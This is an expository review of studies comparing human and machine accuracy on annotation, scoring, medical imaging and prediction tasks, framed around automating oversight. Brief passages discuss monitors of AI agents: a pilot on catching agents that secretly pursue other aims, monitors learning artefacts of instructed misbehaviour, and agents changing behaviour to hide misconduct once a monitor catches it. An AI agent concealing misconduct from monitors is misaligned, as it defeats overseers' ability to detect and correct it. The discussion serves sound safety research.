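Marking schoolwork is an oversight task that people have tried to automate for decades. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) pools 890 results from eight studies in which language models scored schoolchildren's short written answers. All the studies used the same ten science and reading questions, from a public competition held more than a decade ago. Each result measures how closely one model's scores agreed with human scores on one question.

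The measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK. Like ordinary kappa it corrects for luck, but it also penalises large disagreements more than small ones, by squaring the gap between the two scores:

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Suppose two people mark 100 answers from 0 to 2, and each gives 30 zeros, 40 ones and 30 twos. If they assigned those marks at random, the average squared difference between their marks would be 1.2. If they differ by one point on 20 answers, the average squared difference is 0.2 and QWK is 1 − 0.2/1.2 = 0.83. If they differ by two points on 20 answers, the average squared difference is 0.8 and QWK falls to 1 − 0.8/1.2 = 0.33, although they still agree on 80 answers.

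For each question, Hardy used the QWK between human scorers to predict the QWK between models and humans, adjusting for the size and type of model and for whether the question tested reading. The estimated effect of human agreement was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.28. In six other versions of the analysis, the estimate was between −0.02 and 0.03. Models agreed less with human scorers on reading questions than on science questions. GPT-style models, which generate text one piece at a time, did worse than older "encoder" models, which read the whole answer at once. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because researchers had trained all the encoder models on scored answers but had only prompted many of the GPT-style ones.

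The question on which human scorers agreed most was also the hardest for the models. It asked pupils to name one trait of Rose, a character in a story, and to support it with a detail. Human scorers reached a QWK of 0.968, the best model 0.734 and GPT-4 0.495. Pupils often wrote that Rose was "frustrated" or "helping". The models often accepted these answers, although human scorers easily see that they describe passing feelings or actions rather than traits. Giving the models more detailed instructions and the full story made little difference.

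The 890 results are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they involve only ten different human scores, one per question. With ten tasks and an observed correlation of exactly zero, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.63 and 0.63. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of ten tasks would detect it at the usual standard of significance only about three times in ten. The models are also old. The most recent are GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, and many date from before 2020.

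Hardy concludes that agreement between human scorers helps check the quality of labels but does not predict how well a model will perform. Ten questions are too few to show that agreement fails to predict performance in general. The question about Rose is better evidence, because one clear case can refute the rule that a machine will do well wherever people agree almost perfectly.

### Classifying political texts

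A study with a wider range of tasks found the opposite. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) used one yes-or-no classification task from each of 14 political science papers. One task, for example, was to decide whether a text contains negative campaigning. The three researchers, all PhD students in political science, and 13 language models each classified 100 texts per task. They all used the same written instructions, and the researchers did not discuss difficult cases.

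They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which resembles kappa but allows any number of judges. Agreement among the three humans ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric. On the seven tasks where the humans agreed more, their α averaged 0.61, and all the models except the oldest agreed with them with an α between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the humans' α averaged 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them was between 0.29 and 0.44.

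Part of this relationship comes from scoring the models by their agreement with these same three people. As the earlier arithmetic on label noise showed, inconsistent labels lower the score of even a perfect model. Nakamura and colleagues have better evidence that the same texts are difficult for people and models, because it doesn't use human labels to score the models. They calculated how often two randomly chosen models would label a text differently. On the seven tasks with higher human agreement, this was 7.5% for texts on which the three humans were unanimous and 25% for texts on which they disagreed. The difference was nearly the same on the other seven tasks.

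To test why, the researchers took a task on which the humans had agreed poorly (α of about 0.27) and rewrote its instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the humans rose to 0.64, and agreement between the humans and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two of the smaller models got worse, perhaps because the new instructions were longer and more complicated. So a low human score may come from unclear instructions, which a company can fix before it decides whether a machine could do the work.

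Nakamura and colleagues also had 165 paid online workers classify some of the texts. The workers agreed with the PhD students much less than the models did, on both the easier and the harder tasks, so a forecast based on the workers' scores would have been far too pessimistic.

*Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), a smaller study of anthropological records, had a similar result. Two people and several models recorded whether descriptions of rituals mentioned each of six features, such as singing. The study scored the models with F1, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. Across the six features, F1 correlated at 0.61 with the two people's agreement, measured by kappa. The study's figures give little support for its description of human agreement as an approximate ceiling on the models.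 For singing, the two people reached a kappa of 0.92 but the models' average F1 was only 0.57, so something other than human disagreement was limiting the models.

### Twenty-six language tasks

Both of those studies used agreement between people as the human score. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) measured human accuracy directly, by giving people and machines the same tests and scoring both against the same existing labels. The tests covered 16 datasets, some in several languages, for a total of 26 combinations of task and language. People and machines classified texts, grouped them by topic, ranked documents by relevance and rated how similar two sentences were.

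The main comparison was with 13 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Across the 26 tasks, people averaged 77.6 and the best model 80.1, which put people fourth overall. The differences were much larger on some tasks. People beat every model on four tasks, all in languages other than English. On judging whether Arabic texts were positive or negative, for example, people scored 95.0 and the best model 77.5. On grouping English-language forum posts by topic, people scored 68.8 and the best model 100.

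El Assadi and colleagues then gave nine general-purpose language models the same instructions as the people. They left out the grouping tasks because it was hard to get usable answers from the models. Over the remaining 19 combinations, the rank correlation between human and model scores was 0.52. A rank correlation compares only the order of the tasks, from worst score to best, and equals 1 when both orders are identical. For individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.57.

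This is the most direct estimate of how well human accuracy predicts machine accuracy across tasks, but it is imprecise. With 19 combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. If it is 0.52, a simple linear forecast from the human score would have a typical error only about 15% smaller than guessing the average for every task.

The human scores are rough. One or two of the study's co-authors, who had no special training in the tasks, did each task on 20 to 50 examples. Their score of 45.8% on recognising emotions in short messages has a 95% interval from 33% to 60%. Random error of this size usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is.

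El Assadi and colleagues warn that models often appear superhuman on the tasks where people disagree most. On the emotion task, the best embedding model scored 75.4 and people scored 45.8, but agreement between people was low, with a kappa of only 0.39. One message in that dataset, from someone who felt "very cheated" by a partner who played games all day, is labeled "joy". On grouping research papers by field, the best model scored 84.6 and people scored 49.2, but the two people's groupings were no more alike than chance would produce. They argue that in such cases a model may be reproducing the habits of whoever made the labels, without understanding the texts any better than people do.

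The warning is sound for the emotion task, but the study's own results show that it doesn't explain every machine advantage. Models were significantly better than people on 12 of the 26 combinations, and four of those were document-ranking tasks on which people agreed well with each other. The margins on those four were smaller, at 7 to 14 points instead of 30 or more. The research papers are also a doubtful example. Their labels come from the subject categories under which they were published, so a model that recovers those categories has learned something about how researchers classify their work, even if two outsiders would have grouped the papers differently.

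The general-purpose language models did worst relative to people on the tasks where people agreed most. On document ranking, people averaged 88.3 and the best of the nine models scored 78.0. On English sentiment, the two people agreed only weakly (kappa 0.24) and averaged 77.5, while GPT-5 scored 100. High human agreement made the human score more trustworthy, but it did not mean the models would match it.

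### Cases that people find hard

An overall score on a task doesn't show which cases people get right. If machines fail on the same cases as people, a company can send the difficult ones to a specialist, but otherwise nobody will know which ones to send.

van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, tested this with 200 Dutch word puzzles. Each gives three clues to different meanings of one word. The clues for *advocaat*, for example, are a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession. Three native speakers attempted each puzzle, and on average they solved 54%. The table shows how often three of the models solved the same puzzles, grouped by how many of the three people had succeeded.

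| People who solved it | Puzzles | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 41.5% | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 55.8% | 78.9% | 95.3% |

All three models did better on puzzles that more people had solved, so the order of difficulty is partly the same for people and models. But the level of accuracy differed, since GPT-5.6 Sol, with its longest reasoning setting, solved nearly three quarters of the puzzles that none of the three people solved. Van Noord and Voors looked at those puzzles and could not find a single reason for the model's success.

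A puzzle that three people failed may still be solvable by other people. If all 200 puzzles had been equally hard, all three people would still have failed on about 19 by chance. The other 24 or so were probably harder for people, and GPT-5.6 Sol must have solved some of those too, since it failed on only about 12 of the 43. Producing a word is also a different task from checking someone else's work, so the size of this gap may not be the same in oversight.

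Models can also fail where most people succeed. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compares people and models on 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*, in which players form as many words as they can from seven letters. Each puzzle had results from 10,000 players, so the human figures contain very little sampling error. The rank correlation between how often people missed a word and how often models missed it was between 0.28 and 0.42. But between 83% and 91% of players found "data", "loll" and "acai", while the models missed these words 94% to 98% of the time. Tuck and Verma think the models missed them because their spelling is unusual for English. The models were fairly small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, so stronger models may not make the same mistakes.

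*When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and language models on misleading sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", asking whether the man had hunted the deer. The sentence doesn't say so, but many readers think it does. People answered such questions correctly only 37% of the time. The study sorted the sentences into six types, for instance by whether the animal or person was a plausible thing to hunt. The order of difficulty of the six types was much the same for all the models as for people. For individual sentences, small models matched the human order much less well than large ones. A forecaster could therefore use human scores to predict which types would be harder for a model, but would be less able to predict which sentences within a type a small model would get wrong.

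Even the order of sentence types by difficulty can differ between people and models when the types have less in common. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) compared seven sentence structures and again found that larger models were mostly closer to people. The main difference was that misleading sentences of this kind ranked as harder for the models than for people.

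*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested whether models could replace human testing by estimating which questions students find hard. It used more than 20 models and questions in fields such as medicine and mathematics. The models' estimates matched each other better than they matched students' actual difficulties, and larger models were not reliably better. Strong models had trouble reproducing a weaker student's mistakes, even when instructed to answer as one. They were also poor at predicting their own failures.

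### How long the task takes people

Another possible predictor is the time a task takes a skilled person. On software tasks, models succeed less often as that time increases. METR uses this relationship to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long tasks take skilled people when the model succeeds on 50% of them.

The time people need can distinguish tasks on which their accuracy is the same. If competent engineers eventually finish every task on a list, their accuracy is 100% and can't help predict which tasks a model will fail, but the time they needed might range from a minute to a week. Time also doesn't depend on whether people agree about the right answer, although it does depend on who was tested and how well they knew the material.

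The time a person takes is harder to interpret for oversight work, because a review may take long for reasons that hardly affect a machine. An engineer can need a day to read a long log even if the only misconduct in it is one obvious command. A short log may take two minutes even if it contains too little evidence to decide the case. In a small pilot in January 2026, METR found no convincing link between how long tasks take people and how easily monitors catch agents that secretly do something else. METR thinks this is probably due to limitations of the experiment.

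### Why the results differ

A correlation depends on how much the tasks in a study differ from each other. Suppose human and machine scores correlate at ρ across all the tasks one might study, and a researcher picks a set in which the human scores are less spread out. If u is the spread in that set divided by the spread across all tasks, and the relationship is linear, the researcher can expect a correlation of

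r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

With ρ = 0.6 and a third of the full spread, r is 0.24, which a study of ten tasks would almost never detect. This problem, called range restriction, probably affects Hardy's analysis, because all ten questions come from one competition and ask for short answers that people score with similar rubrics. The 14 political science tasks, by contrast, ranged from near-perfect human agreement to none. Two similar tasks, such as reviewing code in two programming languages, are more like the exam questions, so a forecaster comparing them should expect human scores to help less.

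Studies that score models against human judgments can also show a correlation because inconsistent labels lower both human and machine scores. This helps explain the results for political texts and rituals, and part of the correlation in *HUME*, where the badly labelled emotion task has one of the lowest scores for both people and models. Hardy's human and machine scores also both depend on the labels, yet they show no relationship, which suggests either that the labels for the ten questions were about equally good or that the models' own weaknesses hid the effect. Inconsistent labels can't create a correlation on oversight tasks where the right answer doesn't depend on human judgment, such as predicting whether a program crashes. For those tasks, annotation studies may overstate how well human accuracy predicts machine accuracy.

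A correlation also describes only the order of the tasks, but someone deciding whether to automate a review needs to know how accurate the machine will be. On the 43 Dutch puzzles that no human solved, accuracy ranged from 2.7% for one small reasoning model to 72.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the eight studies of exam scoring, the median QWK ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 on the same ten questions. The human scores were identical in each comparison, so the differences must come from the model and how researchers trained or prompted it.

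## Experiments in which machines far exceeded experts

Human and machine accuracy are only loosely correlated across tasks, and on a few tasks machines are far more accurate than experts. The best-studied example is identifying a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists routinely examine these photographs for signs of disease, but they do no better than chance at this task, while a neural network trained on enough labelled photographs is usually right.

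### The sex of a patient from a retinal photograph

In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin and colleagues (2018) trained a network on almost 1.8 million retinal images, mainly to predict risk factors for heart disease such as blood pressure and smoking. The network also predicted the patient's sex, with an AUROC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists knew of no difference between male and female retinas that would let them do this by eye.

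Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) then came close to the original result in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. These clinicians used a commercial tool that builds a network without programming, and trained it on 173,819 photographs from the UK Biobank, a large health study. On later photographs from the same study, the network reached an AUROC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%.

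On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, accuracy fell to 78.6%. Most of that drop came from diseased eyes. The network was right for 85.4% of the photographs with a healthy fovea (the centre of the retina) and 69.4% of those with a diseased one. Its accuracy was a surprisingly high 77% on 714 Biobank photographs that specialists had set aside as too poor to grade. One of its recorded errors may have been correct, because the patient's reported sex differed from their genetic sex and the network's answer matched the genetic sex.

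The Biobank had also supplied some of Poplin's images, so this check was only partly independent. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, a review, reports that Munk and colleagues reached lower AUROCs of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans of the retina.

### What fifteen minutes of training did

Korot and colleagues did not test any ophthalmologists. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) gave 26 ophthalmologists and 31 lay people 100 pairs of photographs, each showing a man's eye and a woman's, and asked them to pick the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the lay people 52.0%, neither significantly different from chance. AUROC also measures the share of pairs ranked correctly, so these scores are directly comparable with the AUROC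 of 0.97.

The researchers had already trained a small network of their own on 3,306 photographs and used software that highlights the parts of an image that drive the network's answer. From the highlighted parts, they identified 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. When they measured these in 100 new photographs, nine held up, and five of those nine held up in another 400. Men's retinas had longer blood vessels, with more branches and more branching points. The vessels also covered more of the upper quarter nearest the temple, and the area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was darker.

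Both groups then watched a short presentation about these features and practised on 50 pairs with feedback, which took about 15 minutes. On a second test of 100 pairs, without feedback, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the lay people 66.2%.

The first human score therefore measured whether people knew what to look for, and was almost no evidence of how well human eyes could read the photographs. Fifteen minutes of training raised the lower bound on that ability by 14 points. Years of experience looking at retinas made no difference to scores before or after the training. Delavari and colleagues compare this with research on sorting day-old chicks by sex, which takes professionals years to master. Once researchers had identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to novices, the novices performed about as well as the professionals.

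No group took the test twice without training, so practice may explain some of the gain, although people are unlikely to learn much from 100 guesses without feedback. The individual features are weak cues. Even the most useful one, the number of branching points, differs by only 0.3 standard deviations between the average man and the average woman. If the measurements are normally distributed, a person using that feature alone would get about 58% of pairs right, so people who reached 66% were probably combining several cues.

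After training, people did about as well as the small network whose behaviour had suggested the features, which scored 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another. Delavari and colleagues take this as a sign that people had learned to use the same information as the network. Equal scores are weak evidence for that, because the network may have used other features. Networks with more training data do much better. Berk, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from small data*, reached at most 0.72 with a training set about a thousandth the size of Poplin's.

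| Judge | Training | AUROC, or share of pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | None for this task | 0.52 |
| Ophthalmologists | About 15 minutes | 0.66 |
| Network of Berk and colleagues | 1,746 images | 0.72 |
| Network of Delavari and colleagues | 3,306 images | 0.66 to 0.73 |
| Network of Korot and colleagues | 173,819 images | 0.93 |
| Network of Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 images | 0.97 |

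These scores come from different test images, so small differences between rows mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. A pilot project with 2,000 labelled photographs would have suggested the task was barely worth automating.

### Race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays from the same collections as the training images, the AUROC for identifying Black patients was between 0.98 and 0.99. It was 0.91 for neck X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms.

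The evidence about human accuracy in this comparison is much weaker than it appears. The main text of the article reports no experiment in which radiologists tried to guess a patient's race. It refers instead to a widely held but "tacit" belief among radiologists that the task is almost impossible. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, stated that human experts cannot do it. The published version more cautiously describes the task as "generally not understood to be possible" for them. Five radiologists took part in the project, but their job was to inspect maps showing which image regions had influenced the networks.

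The radiologists' belief may well be right, since ophthalmologists held a similar belief about sex and scored at chance when tested. But a forecaster should record the human score for this task as unknown. If radiologists could reach 65% when asked, the networks would still be far ahead, but the case would no longer show machines succeeding where experts detect no signal.

### Heart function from the electrocardiogram

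An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors use it to find rhythm problems and signs of a heart attack, but they normally order an ultrasound to learn how strongly the heart pumps. In *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, Attia and colleagues (2019) used records from 44,959 patients who had undergone both tests to train a network. They trained it to predict from the electrocardiogram alone whether the ultrasound would show a weak heart, meaning one whose main chamber pushes out 35% or less of its blood with each beat.

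On 52,870 other patients, the AUROC was 0.93. The network detected 86% of the patients with a weak heart and wrongly flagged 14% of those without one. Some of those false alarms were early warnings, since among patients with normal-looking ultrasounds, those the network flagged were about four times as likely as the rest to develop a weak heart later.

The study's headline results include no scores for cardiologists reading the same recordings, so the human baseline is again an inference, this time from medical practice. The inference is reasonable because doctors would not routinely order an ultrasound if they could get the answer from a cheaper test they already had.

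The network's performance can change between populations. In 2021 researchers ran it on 4,277 adults from a general population study in Russia, and the AUROC fell to 0.82. At the original study's cutoff score, the network caught only 27% of the weak hearts, though this figure is imprecise because only about 26 people in the sample had one. The same year, Yao and colleagues published a randomised trial with more than 22,000 patients in ordinary clinics. Doctors who received the network's results diagnosed a weak heart in 2.1% of their patients within 90 days, compared with 1.6% for doctors who did not.

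### Predicting research results from text

The medical examples all involve images or signals that people may be poorly equipped to read. Two studies of text found similar gaps on tasks that experts consider part of their expertise.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test in which each item pairs the original abstract of a recent neuroscience paper with a version whose findings have been changed to be plausible but wrong. The task is to pick the original. The researchers counted whichever version a language model assigned the higher probability as its choice, rather than asking it for an answer. The models averaged 81% accuracy, and 171 neuroscience experts averaged 63%. Restricting the comparison to the experts who knew most about each topic raised the human score only to 66%.

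A model might have recognised the original abstract from its training data, or noticed that the altered sentences read awkwardly. Luo and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation and found none. They also removed the background and methods, leaving only the sentences that contained the results, and accuracy fell sharply. If the models had been relying on clumsy editing, accuracy should have stayed nearly as high. In a follow-up, *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love trained a very small model, with 124 million parameters, on neuroscience papers alone, and it roughly matched the human experts. Predicting a typical result therefore seems to depend largely on statistical patterns in a literature that no individual has time to read.

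Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a language model could predict which of two research ideas would score better on a set of benchmarks. They took the ideas and results from published papers. Their system was GPT-4.1, trained on about 6,000 pairs of ideas and given a tool for finding related papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 test pairs, which came from papers published after the model's training data ended. On a set of language-processing ideas that 25 experts also judged, the system was right 64.4% of the time and the experts 48.9%.

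The comparison with experts probably used a small sample, since the two percentages correspond exactly to 29 and 22 correct answers out of 45. If the set did contain 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be from about 34% to 63%, and the gap between them and the system could be partly luck. The result for the full test set is much more reliable, as is the finding that strong models without the extra training, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing even with the same search tool. These models resembled the ophthalmologists before their 15 minutes of instruction. They had plenty of relevant knowledge but had never learned which ideas went on to succeed. The trained system still scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas, whose results could not have leaked into any training data.

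### How a neighbourhood voted

The gap is much smaller on a task that draws on everyday experience. In 2021 the *New York Times* ran a quiz that showed readers a Google Street View image and asked them to guess whether most voters in that neighbourhood had chosen Donald Trump or Joe Biden in 2020. In *Trucks Don't Mean Trump* (2022), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Chen and colleagues analysed more than 16 million guesses about 10,000 images and trained a network on 52,025 other images.

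Individual readers were right 62.7% of the time. The majority verdict of the roughly 1,600 people who saw each image was right 70.7% of the time, and the network was right 74.0%. Readers guessed Trump too often, and correcting the majority verdicts for that tendency raised their accuracy to 72.1%. Taking the majority verdict therefore closes 8 of the 11 points between a typical reader and the network, and the correction closes another 1.4. Only the remaining 2 points or so come from the network interpreting the images better than the crowd did.

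Some of those 2 points come from misleading stereotypes. The researchers selected 21 images for which most readers had guessed Trump but the best statistical estimate strongly favoured Biden. Only 19% of those neighbourhoods had voted for Trump. Pickup trucks appeared in 71% of the 21 images, compared with 41% of images in general, and all 21 showed wide open sky. Readers were right that trucks and low density are associated with Trump voters, but they gave these cues too much weight.

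Combining the crowd's and the network's verdicts raised accuracy only to 75.1%, and the network had stopped improving well before it had used all its training images. People already knew most of what a single street scene can reveal about an election, so the network had little left to learn. Pooling people's guesses would help much less with retinal photographs, because each guess contains almost no information.

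### Whether the models exploit artefacts

A network that outperforms experts may have learned something about the dataset instead of the thing it is supposed to detect. If a hospital photographs most of its male patients with a newer camera, a network trained to identify patients' sex could score well there by recognising the camera, but it would fail elsewhere. Researchers check for this with external validation, testing the network on cases from places that supplied none of its training data.

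The networks that predict race from chest X-rays remained accurate on collections they weren't trained on. Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on each of three large collections and tested it on the other two. The AUROC for Black patients stayed between 0.95 and 0.99. For chest CT scans, it fell from 0.96 to 0.87 in one outside collection and to 0.90 in another.

External validation cannot rule out a shortcut that works at every hospital. If some diseases are more common among Black patients across the country, a network could predict race from disease at any hospital there. Gichoya and colleagues therefore tried to predict race from the suspected shortcuts alone. Body-mass index gave an AUROC of 0.55, the list of diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and age, sex, diagnoses and build together gave at most 0.65. The networks could also still predict race after the researchers had filtered out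 so much of the image that the radiologists on the team could not tell it was an X-ray.

Other results leave some room for doubt. When the researchers trained a network on chest X-rays with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUROC was only 0.75, though a smaller training set may explain part of that drop. Jabbour and colleagues had earlier reached only 0.66 on X-rays from 1,296 patients, which Gichoya and colleagues attribute to how that team trained its network. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that the settings used to take and process an X-ray affect the predictions, so at least part of the signal comes from how hospitals make the images rather than from the patients' bodies.

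The evidence that networks detect something real is better for retinal photographs, because the differences that Delavari and colleagues identified are anatomical, they appeared again in new patients, and people who learned about them improved. A later study, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025), matched men and women with diabetic eye disease for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity. Its networks still reached 0.72 and 0.75 with only 2,071 training images.

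The same danger applies to monitors for AI agents. Researchers often obtain examples of misconduct by instructing an agent to misbehave, and a monitor trained on those logs may learn to recognise traces of the instructions. Testing it on more logs from the same experiment would not reveal the problem. The equivalent of testing at an outside hospital would be to test the monitor on misconduct that a different team planted, or that an agent committed without any instruction.

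### Conditions that the tasks share

All of these studies took the correct answers from a source other than expert judgement, such as a patient's record, an ultrasound scan, a benchmark result or an election count. This was essential because experts cannot label a pattern they do not see.

The machines also learned from far more examples than a person could study. BrainBench is a partial exception because nobody trained the models on pairs of abstracts, but their training data included a large share of the literature the findings came from.

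The signal was also stable. Retinal blood vessels do not change in response to being analysed, so a pattern learned from one group of patients remains useful for the next. However, an AI agent that is trying to hide its misconduct may change its behaviour once a monitor starts to catch it.

Finally, the people had received little or no feedback. Ophthalmologists have the patient's file, so they never need to guess the patient's sex and never find out whether they could. AI researchers learn which of their own ideas work, but only for a few dozen ideas over several years, and they rarely learn whether the ideas they rejected would have worked. Players of the Street View quiz apparently got feedback, though most saw only a handful of images. They had also spent their lives learning what different neighbourhoods look like, and the gap between people and machines was smallest on their task.

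A task can meet these conditions and still be hard for a machine. Poplin's network predicted whether a patient smoked with an AUROC of only 0.71, although it had a vast collection of photographs and labels that did not depend on ophthalmologists. Korot and colleagues reached 0.64, and they could not predict patients' ages at all with the tool that had predicted sex so well. Published examples also overstate how often machines find signals that experts have missed, because researchers seldom publish a network's failure to predict an unlikely trait. When these conditions hold, an expert score near chance is a reason to run a trial with independently labelled cases, but not to expect the trial to succeed.

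## Where experts and machines both level off

On the retinal task, experts scored low even though there was a strong signal to find. On other tasks, a low expert score would have predicted machine performance fairly well. Machines did little better than experts, and more data or more elaborate models barely helped. Performance had reached a plateau, a level at which it stops rising even with better models, more data or more effort.

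A plateau in accuracy can have four causes. The inputs may not contain the answer, the recorded outcomes may be noisy, there may be too few examples to learn from, or the method may be too weak. If the inputs don't contain the answer, a company that pays to gather more examples will waste its money.

### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with statistical formulas since the 1950s. Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and a formula predicted the same outcome, such as whether a parolee would reoffend. In nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

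*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 comparisons of experts and formulas from psychology and medicine. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In about half of the studies, the two were roughly tied. Forecasts of a formula's accuracy based on the experts' accuracy would usually have been close, with a slight tendency to be too low.

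These ties do not show that the experts had reached the highest possible accuracy. Many of the formulas only added up a handful of recorded cues, and the main advantage of a weighted sum over a person is consistency, as the lens model shows. Richer inputs or a more flexible model might have given higher accuracy.

### Predicting how families fare

The Fragile Families Challenge tested whether modern methods and far richer data would improve predictions. In it, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families with a 15-year-old child (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The outcomes were the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), whether the family faced eviction, how much material hardship it suffered, and whether the child's main carer lost a job or took part in job training.

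The teams had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine. They were also given the six outcomes for half the families and had to predict them for the other half. The organisers kept the final test results hidden until the contest closed, so no team could tune its model to them.

The best predictions had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average for every family. A benchmark model with four variables chosen by an expert came close to the best entries and beat many of the others. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measure, from age nine, of the outcome or something close to it.

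The challenge has no human baseline in the usual sense, because nobody asked experts to read each family's file and predict the outcomes. The benchmark is the nearest substitute, because it relies on an expert's knowledge of which cues matter. The 160 teams had thousands of additional variables but improved on the benchmark only slightly.

Weak methods are an unlikely explanation. The teams used many different techniques, yet even the two most different sets of predictions for an outcome were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. Averaging the entries helped little. Every team also struggled with the same families, mostly those with unusual outcomes, such as the few that faced eviction. But all the teams learned from the same group of about 2,000 families, so a shortage of examples could still be the cause.

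Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked for the causes by interviewing 40 of the families. They concentrated on children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted. To organise what they heard, they split the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y|X))²]

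Y is a child's grade average, X is everything on record about the child, and f(X) is the model's prediction. The first term on the right is irreducible error, the spread of grades among children with identical records. The second is learning error, the distance between the model's prediction and the true average for those children. A better model or more examples can reduce only the learning error. Reducing the irreducible error requires using different inputs or predicting a different outcome.

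Many of the stories were about things missing from the record. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy called Charles, who reported 1.75. He was attending an online school from the basement that term and often played video games there, which no survey at age nine could have captured. His mother put a stop to it, and his grades recovered.

The survey recorded other facts too coarsely. One girl, Hennessey, had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. In fact the two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Hennessey reported a grade point average of 1.25, while the prediction was 2.71. The interviews did not reveal a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

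Lundberg and colleagues think learning error was probably large too. Even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000 and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a model would have 500,500 parameters to estimate from 2,121 children. They also point out that 12,942 yes-or-no variables allow more combinations than there have ever been people. The number of combinations alone doesn't show that learning is hard, since networks learn from photographs, which have even more possible combinations of pixels. Learning depends on whether a fairly simple pattern connects the inputs to the outcome, and nobody has found one for school grades.

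The interviews cannot show how much each part contributes. A reason for a bad result is also easy to find afterwards, and the interviews do not show how many other children went through something similar and kept their grades up. Noise in the reported grades is unlikely to be the main cause, because it could explain an R² of 0.2 by itself only if about 80% of the variation in those grades were random error.

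### Hundreds of outcomes and a whole population

Two studies from 2026 tested whether the challenge had simply picked difficult outcomes or too small a dataset. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) used one long-running survey to predict hundreds of life outcomes, with thousands of models for each. Most outcomes were not very predictable, and the best models were only slightly better than an extremely simple benchmark. Predictability varied only weakly by type of outcome. The six outcomes in the original challenge were therefore not unusually hard to predict.

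*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some used survey answers and others used government registers covering the whole population. Their methods ranged from logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for yes-or-no outcomes, to a large language model. The advanced methods did no better than the classical ones. The best F1 score was 0.76 with the survey and 0.59 with the registers.

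The registers contain many examples, so a shortage of them is unlikely to explain why birth predictions level off. A more plausible explanation is that the registers lack the right information, such as whether people want a child, which researchers can ask about in a survey. The two F1 scores are not strictly comparable, because F1 depends on how common births are in each group.

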